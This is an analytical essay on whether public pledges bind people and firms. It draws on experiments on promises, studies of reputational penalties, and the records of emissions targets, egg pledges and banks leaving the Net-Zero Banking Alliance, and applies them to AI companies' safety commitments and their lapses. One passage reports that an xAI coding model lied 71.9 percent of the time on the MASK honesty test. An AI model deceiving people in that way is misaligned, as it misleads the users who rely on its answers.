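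The telephone message did seem to help: in a secondary analysis, practices that added it dispensed about 18 fewer items per 1,000 patients. Callers heard that the practice's doctors did not prescribe antibiotics for infections that usually get better on their own. No individual doctor promised anything in the recording, but every patient who called for an appointment could hear it. A public statement may therefore work by changing what its audience asks for, even if it does little to commit the person it describes.

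### Announcing a goal instead of pursuing it

Telling other people about a plan can also make someone less likely to carry it out. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) describes four small experiments with students at German universities. In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down two study plans for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' plans but told the others that their page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be discarded. Students whose plans were read reported afterwards that they had acted on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for the others.

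In another experiment, psychology students who had said they intended to study videos of therapy sessions got a chance to watch a 40-minute one. Students strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists watched for 28 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their stated intention and 39 minutes if she hadn't. Students with a weaker commitment to that career watched for about 31 minutes either way.

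Gollwitzer and colleagues think recognition gives people a premature sense of being who they want to be. In their last experiment, law students who told a small group about their career plans said they felt more like jurists afterward than those who kept their plans private.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the Los Angeles trial. The students' plans were often vague, such as taking reading assignments more seriously, and nobody was going to check on them. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if people stated specific standards that an audience could check. The experiments were also tiny. The comparison between 28 and 39 minutes involved only 13 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

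Publishing a safety framework may earn an AI company's leaders a reputation for caution before they have had to give anything up. If they already feel they run a responsible company, they may see less need to prove it when a model crosses a limit. An if-then commitment should be less vulnerable to this danger than a statement of values, because it specifies what the company must do.

### Commitment to a failing course

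People can also stick to a decision after they should have dropped it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who chose which division to fund and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Those who learned that a predecessor had made the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing course when they need to justify having chosen it.

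Pressure from others can make this worse. In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), students playing an administrator put more money into a failing policy when their job was insecure and the board had resisted the policy from the start. Observers may also reward persistence. Staw and Ross's *Commitment in an Experimenting Society* (1980) found that people thought more highly of an administrator who stuck to one policy than of one who tried several, especially if the policy eventually succeeded.

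Staw's results are more worrying than reassuring for anyone relying on a company's safety pledge, although this research could be taken to mean that public commitments are powerful enough to make leaders keep a pledge even after it has stopped making sense. His students were defending an investment, and a company that reaches its own red line usually has one to defend too. It has promised to stop, but it has also spent heavily on the model that it would have to stop developing. Executives who approved that spending have a reason to justify it by going ahead.

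### Promises nobody can check

Economists study promises with games played for real money. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the proceeds or keep more for himself. When the second player could send a message first, he often promised to share, and messages made sharing more common. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, arguing that a promise raises the other player's expectations and that people dislike letting others down.

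The players may instead have kept their promises to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the game under a double-blind procedure, meant to stop players worrying about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which suggests that players kept their promises for internal reasons.

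In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others. In each round, 192 German students chatted in pairs by computer, and the program then randomly gave one student in each pair a choice. She could keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Most students had promised during the chat to choose the generous option. Recipients never learned what the other student had chosen, so one who got nothing couldn't tell a broken promise from bad luck.

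After the chat, Vanberg switched half of the recipients to new partners. The students making the choice knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but recipients didn't know whether they had been switched. Recipients who had been promised something therefore expected the same generosity whether or not they had been switched. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, they should have treated those recipients the same in both cases.

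In Vanberg's experiment, students who had made a promise chose the generous option 73 percent of the time when they were still paired with the person they had promised. The figure was 54 percent when they had a new partner who had received a promise from another student, and 52 percent when the new partner had received no promise. The students knew that both groups of partners who had received promises had similar expectations, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

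This is good evidence that a promise can bind people without any punishment, though 27 percent of the students broke theirs to gain €4. It is less clear that a safety pledge would have the same effect, because the students in Vanberg's experiment had just exchanged personal messages with the person who would lose out, while a pledge about biological weapons is addressed to nobody in particular.

The wording matters too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) repeated their game but let players send only a ready-made promise or no message. Players behaved much as they did when they couldn't send messages. Companies may likewise feel less bound by a standard text they sign than by a pledge they write themselves.

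### Why people dislike hypocrites

A company that breaks a safety pledge may also have criticized its rivals for being careless. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan and colleagues (2017) studied how people judge someone who condemns a behavior and secretly engages in it. They argue that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of others falsely signals that they behave better themselves.

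Their experiments support this. People took a speaker's condemnation of a wrong as stronger evidence of his good behavior than a direct statement that he didn't do it. They also judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who lied outright about his own conduct. If the same is true of companies, one that attacks a competitor's safety practices and then copies them will look worse than one that only breaks a promise about its own conduct.

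People did not think badly of someone who condemned a behavior but admitted to doing it sometimes, even though his actions still contradicted his values. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help. People's judgment depended on whether the speaker had misled anyone about the behavior he condemned.

An apology after getting caught is different, because by then the false signal has already misled people. The closest equivalent for a company would be to say, when it makes the pledge, that it might not keep it if competitors raced ahead. As with a vague pledge, that should reduce the penalty for backing out later but also make the pledge less reassuring.

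Jordan and colleagues asked people about moral condemnation by individuals, not promises by companies. A company can make a safety pledge sincerely and later find it inconvenient. The false-signal theory gives people less reason to resent a company that backs out for that reason, but outsiders seldom know whether the pledge was sincere.

### When someone else made the pledge

In nearly all these experiments, the person who made a commitment also decided whether to keep it. In a company, a policy team may write a pledge, the chief executive may announce it, and a product manager may have to decide two years later whether to keep it. Students in Vanberg's experiment were no more generous to someone who had received another student's promise than to someone who had received none. A new executive might likewise feel free to ignore a predecessor's pledge.

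The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because Vanberg's students had no connection to the person whose promise they inherited. An executive acts for the same company that made the pledge, and customers and courts will treat the pledge as the company's own. Some employees may also have taken their jobs because of the pledge and feel personally bound by it.

A change of leadership can help when the commitment was a mistake. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. The new managers had not made those loans, so they had less need to defend them. By the same reasoning, new leaders would have less need to defend a good pledge that their predecessors had made.

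Loyalty to colleagues can also weaken a pledge. In one version of the line-judging experiment, Deutsch and Gerard offered theater tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. The prize should have given members more reason to trust their own eyes, but they made more than twice as many errors as students who weren't in a group. Seven of the 15 said they had felt an obligation to the others. In *Committed Dishonesty*, people who felt committed to other individuals or groups behaved slightly less honestly, whereas a pledge to be honest made people more honest. An employee who thinks a model has crossed a red line may feel torn between loyalty to colleagues and a pledge to be honest.

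A company could ask the people who will make the decision to sign the pledge, and ask their successors to sign it again. The English posters suggest that signing would achieve little if an assistant filled in the form. The company could also require anyone who wants to depart from the pledge to write down the reason at the time. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and Fox, 2016) tested a similar requirement in a trial at 47 practices. Clinicians wrote fewer unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions when a prompt asked them to justify each one, and also when emails compared them with their peers. Neither method relied on clinicians remembering a promise made months earlier.

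## Market penalties and broken pledges among firms

Many of the students in Vanberg's experiment kept promises that nobody could enforce, but companies may be less scrupulous. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company would keep its promises to customers if its managers did not value honesty and no court would enforce those promises.

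### Reputation as a bond

In their model, a customer who gets worse goods than the seller promised can only stop buying and warn other customers, who then all stop buying too. This isn't always enough to keep sellers honest. In a fully competitive market, the price of good products may only cover the cost of making them. The seller then earns nothing extra from future customers, so it loses nothing when they leave. It does better by selling shoddy goods once at the full price and moving into another business.

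Customers can give a seller a reason to keep its word by paying more than the goods cost to make. The extra income works like a bond that the seller forfeits if it cheats. If that income is 10 a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, it is worth 100 today, because 100 in the bank would pay 10 a year forever. The seller therefore keeps its word if it could gain 80 by cheating, but cheats if it could gain 120, even though it loses every customer.

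The bond is worth less to the seller when the interest rate is higher. At 5 percent interest, the same 10 a year is worth 200, so the seller would not cheat for 120. At 20 percent it is worth only 50, so the seller would cheat for 80. An AI company that expects the next year to decide who leads the industry is in much the same position as a seller facing a high interest rate, because it cares less about income in later years.

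A seller can strengthen the bond by spending money on things it can't resell, such as advertising for its brand name. It recovers that money only through years of sales at the higher price. In Quek's terms advertising is a sunk cost, but here it also helps tie the seller's hands, because a seller that cheats loses the income that would have repaid the spending. A company with many products has a larger bond if customers who feel cheated over one would stop buying the others too. Customers must pay a higher premium to keep the seller honest if they forget about cheating or if new customers arrive who haven't heard about it.

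Klein and Leffler use aspirin as an example. Unbranded products had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent of the market for children's aspirin. Parents apparently paid more for a brand when a bad product would do more harm.

The bond only protects promises whose breach would make customers leave. If 30 percent of the customers in the numerical example would leave over a breach, the seller stands to lose 30 rather than 100. If none would leave, it loses nothing, however much they pay for its products. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave because they received a worse product than they paid for. When an AI company drops a promise about biological weapons, its customers still have the same chatbot, or possibly a more capable one, so they don't have that reason to leave.

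### Separating lost trust from fines

Researchers use share prices to estimate what a company loses when people stop trusting it. In an event study, they estimate how the share price would have moved without the news on the day bad news comes out, based on how the company's shares usually move with the market. The difference between the actual change and this estimate is the abnormal return. They subtract any legal penalties from the abnormal loss and treat the rest as a reputational penalty.

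Suppose a company is worth £1 billion and its shares normally rise and fall in line with the market. A regulator announces that the company misled its customers. The market rises by 1 percent that day, but the company's shares fall by 2 percent, so the abnormal return is −3 percent, a loss of £30 million. If the company must pay a £2 million fine and £3 million in compensation, the reputational penalty is the remaining £25 million. It reflects the lower profits investors expect because customers will be warier or lenders will charge more.

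The method counts everything left over as reputational loss, including the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls. Researchers also need to know when investors learned the news and how large a penalty they expected.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation in which American federal authorities began enforcement action between 1978 and 2002. A company that exaggerates its assets has an inflated share price, which would fall when the truth came out even if nobody trusted the company any less. To isolate the loss caused by reduced trust, Karpoff, Lee and Martin also had to subtract this part of the fall, which they estimated from the assets that companies later wrote off.

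The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38 percent of their value over the days when news came out, for a total of $152.5 billion. Legal penalties account for about 9 percent of that loss and the correction of inflated prices for about 25 percent. The remaining two-thirds, roughly $100 billion, was the reputational penalty, about 7.5 times the legal penalties. Regulators had fined only 47 of the 585 companies.

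About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so investors might have been reacting to businesses that were collapsing anyway. But among the companies that survived, the reputational share of the loss was even larger, at 73 percent. Companies that depended more on informal trust also lost more, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. The study can't show what happens to companies that nobody catches.

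### Who was harmed

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that shares in companies that broke environmental laws also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties could explain. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The first report of an allegation lowered the share price by 1.69 percent on average. Where the penalties were known, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, while the shares lost only 0.62 percent. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to come from damage to reputation, but that could have been chance.

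Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier analysis and confirmed its finding of no significant reputational penalty on average. They found the same with more recent data.

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways, so the contrast could come from something other than who was harmed. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) made a closer comparison using British cases from 2001 to 2011, most of them involving financial companies. At the time, British regulators announced nothing until they had finished investigating and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. In the United States, such news can emerge over several years.

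Armour and his coauthors started with 341 cases and kept the 40 suitable for this analysis. In 26 of them, a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products or delaying an announcement to the market. In the other 14, the company had wronged people it did no business with, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering.

Across the 40 cases, the average reputational penalty was 1.41 percent of the company's value, about nine times the average fine and five times fines and compensation together. The penalty came entirely from cases in which the company harmed customers or investors. In those cases, shares fell by 2.62 percent, and legal payments explained only 0.31 percentage points of that drop. When the victims were outsiders, shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percent, even though the average fine was larger.

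| Misconduct | Cases analyzed | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated accounts, United States | 384 | About 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Harm to customers or investors, Britain | 26 | About 7.5 times fines and compensation |
| Harm to outsiders, Britain | 14 | None detected |
| Environmental violations, United States | 478, with fines known for 148 | None detected |

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have seen as paperwork errors. The gap between the two groups may therefore partly reflect how serious the wrong seemed rather than who was harmed. When Armour and colleagues controlled for the company's size, industry and legal payments, and for whether the case came before or after the financial crisis began, the gap shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points but remained statistically significant.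 Together with the environmental studies, this is good evidence that investors expect companies to lose much more business after harming customers or investors than after harming anyone else.

Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, found that companies exposed for serious environmental or social misconduct do more to improve their reputations afterward, but typically not in ways that help the people they harmed. Whatever the misconduct, the companies aim these efforts at consumers.

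An AI company that leaks its customers' private conversations can therefore expect to lose money. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Corporate Reputations* that the loss of reputation after a data breach reduces the value of a company's shares and its brand. If the same company skips a test for whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it mostly endangers outsiders, and these studies suggest that investors would expect little loss of business as a result. A VoxEU article about the British study concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers or investors.

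These studies provide less evidence about staff, who may resign over harm to strangers. They also can't show how customers would react to a disaster far worse than any in the data, which could harm the customers themselves. They don't measure audience costs either, because a polluter faces the fine whether or not it promised to be clean, and nobody compared polluters that had made such a promise with those that had not.

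### Emissions targets that failed or disappeared

Climate targets are more like the pledges AI companies make, because most companies set them voluntarily and outsiders have an interest in whether they are met. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies' direct emissions were about 5 percent of the world's total.

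The data came from CDP, which surveys companies every year about their emissions and targets. Jiang and her coauthors kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. They counted a target as failed if the company still reported it in the 2021 survey but had fallen short. A target counted as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting it before then without meeting it.

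| Outcome | Companies | Announced the outcome in a press release | Outcome covered by the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Many of the disappearances were probably retreats, although some companies dropped a target in order to set a more ambitious one for a later year. The researchers could estimate outcomes for the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions by a fixed amount, and 63 percent of those would have missed the target. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

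Jiang and her coauthors then looked for a market penalty. They measured abnormal returns over three days around each date when investors could have learned that a company had failed: when CDP gave investors the survey results in October 2021, when the company published its own sustainability report, and when a news story appeared. They found no significant reaction around any of these dates.

The researchers also compared how companies had changed since earlier years. Relative to companies that met their targets, those that missed them did not see significantly worse news coverage or environmental scores from rating agencies, or significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders. The results were similar when the researchers accounted for earlier news about progress, the disruption of the pandemic and how much the industry polluted. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI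 gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

When companies first announced these targets, by contrast, their news coverage became more favorable and their environmental scores rose. Jiang and colleagues describe this combination as an opportunity for a "free lunch". But share prices didn't respond to the announcements either, so investors consistently treated the targets as unimportant.

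Journalists reported 3 of the 88 failures. If people learned of failures only through news coverage, p in the earlier worked example would be about 3 percent. The penalty would then have to be about 29 times the benefit of pledging to deter a company that never meant to keep its word.

The three companies that made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted in their sustainability reports that they missed their targets. Headlines mentioned the missed targets of FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Over the 12 trading days around those stories, their shares did 4.2 and 5.8 percent worse than expected, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the stories caused the losses, and other news could have moved the shares. But if the stories did cause the losses, admitting their failures hurt the companies.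 The researchers found reports from 78 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged it.

Stricter rules didn't clearly help. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, possibly because companies there expected more trouble if they openly failed. Companies whose emissions had received more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. Press attention may push companies to keep their pledges, but companies that expect attention may also choose targets they are sure to meet.

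Companies reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than others in the CDP survey. The study left out companies that stopped answering the survey, on the assumption that they did so for reasons other than missing their targets. It compares companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, not with companies that polluted just as much and never set a target, so it doesn't isolate the audience cost. Still, companies that missed their targets had both cut their emissions less and broken their word, and the researchers found no significant penalty for the two together. A large penalty for breaking their word is therefore unlikely, though with only 88 failures, the researchers could have missed a small one.

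If companies see others miss their targets without penalty, more of them may make promises they don't intend to keep. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, which is consistent with this, but the companies most committed to cutting emissions may also just have set targets first.

### Egg pledges and the campaigners who track them

In 2015 and 2016, animal welfare groups persuaded many of the largest American food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by 2025. McDonald's announced in early 2024 that it had switched completely in the United States, nearly two years early. Such a promise should be as easy to break as a climate target, because the hens have no way to penalize a company that breaks it.

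The groups tracked compliance themselves rather than relying on journalists. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups led by the Humane League, records each company's promise and deadline, asks for progress figures and publishes the names of companies that don't supply them. By its count, companies have kept about nine in ten of the egg pledges due by the end of 2024. A company stays on the list even if it stops mentioning its promise, whereas nobody reported that any of the 320 emissions targets had disappeared.

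Tracking makes a retreat more likely to be noticed, and the campaigners also raise the penalty for it. Most customers wouldn't abandon a restaurant chain over its eggs unprompted, but campaigners can make harm to hens a problem for the company's managers. They can single out one company, protest outside its restaurants, contact its executives and business partners, and continue until it gives in.

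Campaigners also have a reason to carry out their threat to punish a company that breaks its promise. Slantchev found no such reason for voters who merely wish they could commit themselves to punishing a leader. If campaigners let one company break its promise unopposed, the next company they approach will take them less seriously. They negotiate with new companies every year, whereas a voter faces the same leader only a few times.

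The nine-in-ten figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. It comes from the campaigners themselves, and many of the hardest American pledges weren't due until 2025. Kroger, one of the country's largest grocery chains, replaced its promise to be fully cage-free by 2025 with a goal of about 70 percent by 2030. Walmart was also well short of its 2025 goal as the deadline approached, but it had said from the start that the goal depended on supply, affordability and customer demand.

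Grocers probably found their cage-free pledges harder to keep than restaurants did, because shoppers can compare the prices of two cartons, while eggs are a small part of the cost of a restaurant breakfast. California and Massachusetts have restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022, so companies selling there had to change some of their suppliers whether or not they had pledged to. More than four in ten American hens were cage-free by 2025, up from roughly one in ten a decade earlier, but we can't tell how much of that increase came from the pledges.

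The rates at which companies kept their egg and emissions pledges also aren't directly comparable, since buying different eggs may be much easier than cutting emissions. It is more useful to compare what happens to companies that fall short. A food company has to explain itself to an organization that keeps records and holds broken promises against it. An AI company would face something similar if a well-funded group tracked each of its safety promises and could cause it trouble with customers or recruits.

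Campaigners have limited staff and money, however. They can put great pressure on one chain that breaks its promise, but much less on each of 50 chains that miss the same deadline.

### Banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, and publish their progress every year. Membership eventually grew to more than 140 banks.

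Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had followed by January 7. The largest Canadian banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks did so by the spring. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's requirements, but HSBC still left in July and Barclays in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. In October, the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

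Banks can each lose less by leaving together than by leaving alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six banks would gain 30 by leaving, and that campaigners and unhappy clients can inflict a total loss of 60, divided equally among the banks that leave. A bank that leaves alone loses 60, so no bank wants to be the only one. If two have already left, a third would lose 20 and come out 10 ahead. If all six leave, each loses 10. As more banks leave, clients who would have moved their money to a bank that kept its promise also have fewer places to take it.

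Goldman left first, which the example treats as the difficult step, and others followed within weeks. Either Goldman expected little punishment, or it correctly guessed that others would soon leave too. Environmental groups condemned the departures, but many banks kept leaving, which suggests they hadn't seen the earlier ones punished enough to worry them.

The banks also had a strong reason to leave. Republican officials had accused the alliance of organizing a boycott of fossil fuel companies and suggested that membership might break antitrust law. Some states threatened to stop doing business with banks they considered hostile to the oil industry. As with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a powerful audience was punishing companies for keeping a pledge. This pressure could have broken up the alliance even if each bank had expected to leave alone, so the collapse isn't clean evidence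 of the effect of leaving together. As members left, those that remained also became easier to single out.

The pledge may never have constrained the banks much. *Business as Usual* (2024), by the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, found no evidence that member banks cut lending more than non-members did in the high-emission industries that members had targeted for reductions. If they did not, members gave up little while they belonged, and people who cared about the climate had little reason to be angry when they left.

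Most of the banks said when they left that they would keep their own climate targets, which made it hard to say whether they had broken a promise. Some later went further. In February 2025, about two months after leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for the emissions it financed. Because it no longer belonged to a group with common rules and annual reporting, outsiders had less to compare it with.

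AI companies could abandon a shared limit in the same way. If one left, the others could cite its departure, as Barclays cited the banks that had already left. Money in escrow would keep companies to the limit better than public anger would, because each company would lose its whole deposit however many others left, while public anger is divided among everyone who leaves.

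## Audits of the safety commitments AI companies have made

AI companies signed one set of shared safety promises at the White House in 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They put no money in escrow to back either set. Anyone who wanted to hold the companies to these promises first had to find out whether they were keeping them.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their models'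 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later, as long as it explains why in public.

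### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

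OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
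| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for securing model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100 percent in another. Securing weights is the weakest area by either average. The highest average for any area is inflated because half of the companies made no sound or image models, and most of those got full marks by default. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

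All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only about a third had published safety evaluations.

In a study published two years after the first companies signed, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

### What outsiders can and cannot tell

A company can get a low score without having broken its promise. It may guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some promises were also a poor fit for some companies, since a firm that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to guard.

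A high score does not prove that a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Companies also influence their scores by choosing what to publish.

It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, and the next eight scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

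Outsiders can more easily check whether a company published a particular document by the date it promised than how well it guards its model weights.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The French summit began on February 10, 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that 10 of the 16 original signatories had publicly fallen short on at least part of the Seoul promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F.

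By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for on-device AI.

Some of the twelve frameworks lack the central promise from Seoul. In METR's comparison, only six contain conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. The first four are the ones the Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted for weakening their pause commitments.

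In July 2026 the institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover much more than the Seoul commitments. According to Axios, Anthropic came first with a C-plus, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. None of the three answered the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the grading penalizes companies that release their models openly and let customers build in their own safety controls.

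### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". By then, as TIME later pointed out, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

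The card appeared 22 days after the release, on April 16, and had only a brief section on safety. On April 28 Google added 17 pages of detailed results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

Journalists and AI policy specialists noticed the gap first, and campaigners then kept pressing the issue. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its members also emailed their representatives. On August 29, sixty British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

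In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan (2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google acknowledged to TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

Google suffered bad press, a protest and a critical letter, but no fine or reported loss of customers. Its share price is little help in measuring the damage, because Nolan and Kahn's article came out on April 9, the day President Trump's pause on most of his new tariffs sent American shares soaring.

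In November 2025 Google published a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, on a later model. The criticism may have encouraged this, but so may new laws in California and Europe.

### xAI's missing framework

xAI met the Seoul deadline with an eight-page draft. The draft that xAI (2025) published on February 10 applied only to future models that it had not begun to develop. Many of its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The company wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by May 10.

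The Midas Project noticed that the date had passed, which *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported four days later. xAI seems to have offered no public explanation. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI dated its finished framework August 20, which was 102 days after its deadline.

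The finished framework had one unusually clear rule. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the rule made no exceptions based on how people would use a model.

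Neither lapse led to a penalty that outsiders can measure. xAI's shares did not trade publicly, so it had no stock price that could fall. In July 2025, two months after the missed deadline, the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a contract of the same size at the same time, so the department evidently did not penalize xAI or Google for its lapse.

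xAI did get into trouble later. People used Grok to digitally undress others in photographs, which caused a global uproar and drew a response from European regulators. A former engineer also sued, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported. But the uproar was about what Grok had done to people, and would probably have been as loud if xAI had never promised a framework. In Chaudoin's terms, this was a policy effect and not a consistency effect.

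### Arguing over whether anyone broke a promise

Reporters covered both lapses within weeks, whereas they had covered only 3 of the 88 failed emissions targets. Lack of attention therefore doesn't explain why the AI companies escaped punishment. One possible explanation is that vague wording let them deny breaking a promise, so critics had to argue about whether they had before anyone could penalize them.

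The White House commitments call for reports on "significant" new models but set no deadline, so Google's model card for Gemini might still count even though it came three weeks after the model's release. At Seoul, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and it says it did. It also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to Google. The Seoul text mentions sharing details with a company's home government, but for Google that is the American government, not the British one.

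Google's record is weakest on its promise to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in its testing. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls Google's conduct an explicit violation because the company wouldn't answer when reporters asked. Google answered in August, five months after the release.

Other companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Model Republic, which publishes The Midas Project's findings, describes two more disputes from February 2026.

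| Release | Rule in dispute | Company's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report on significant new models | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | Report on significant new models | It was "not a frontier model" |
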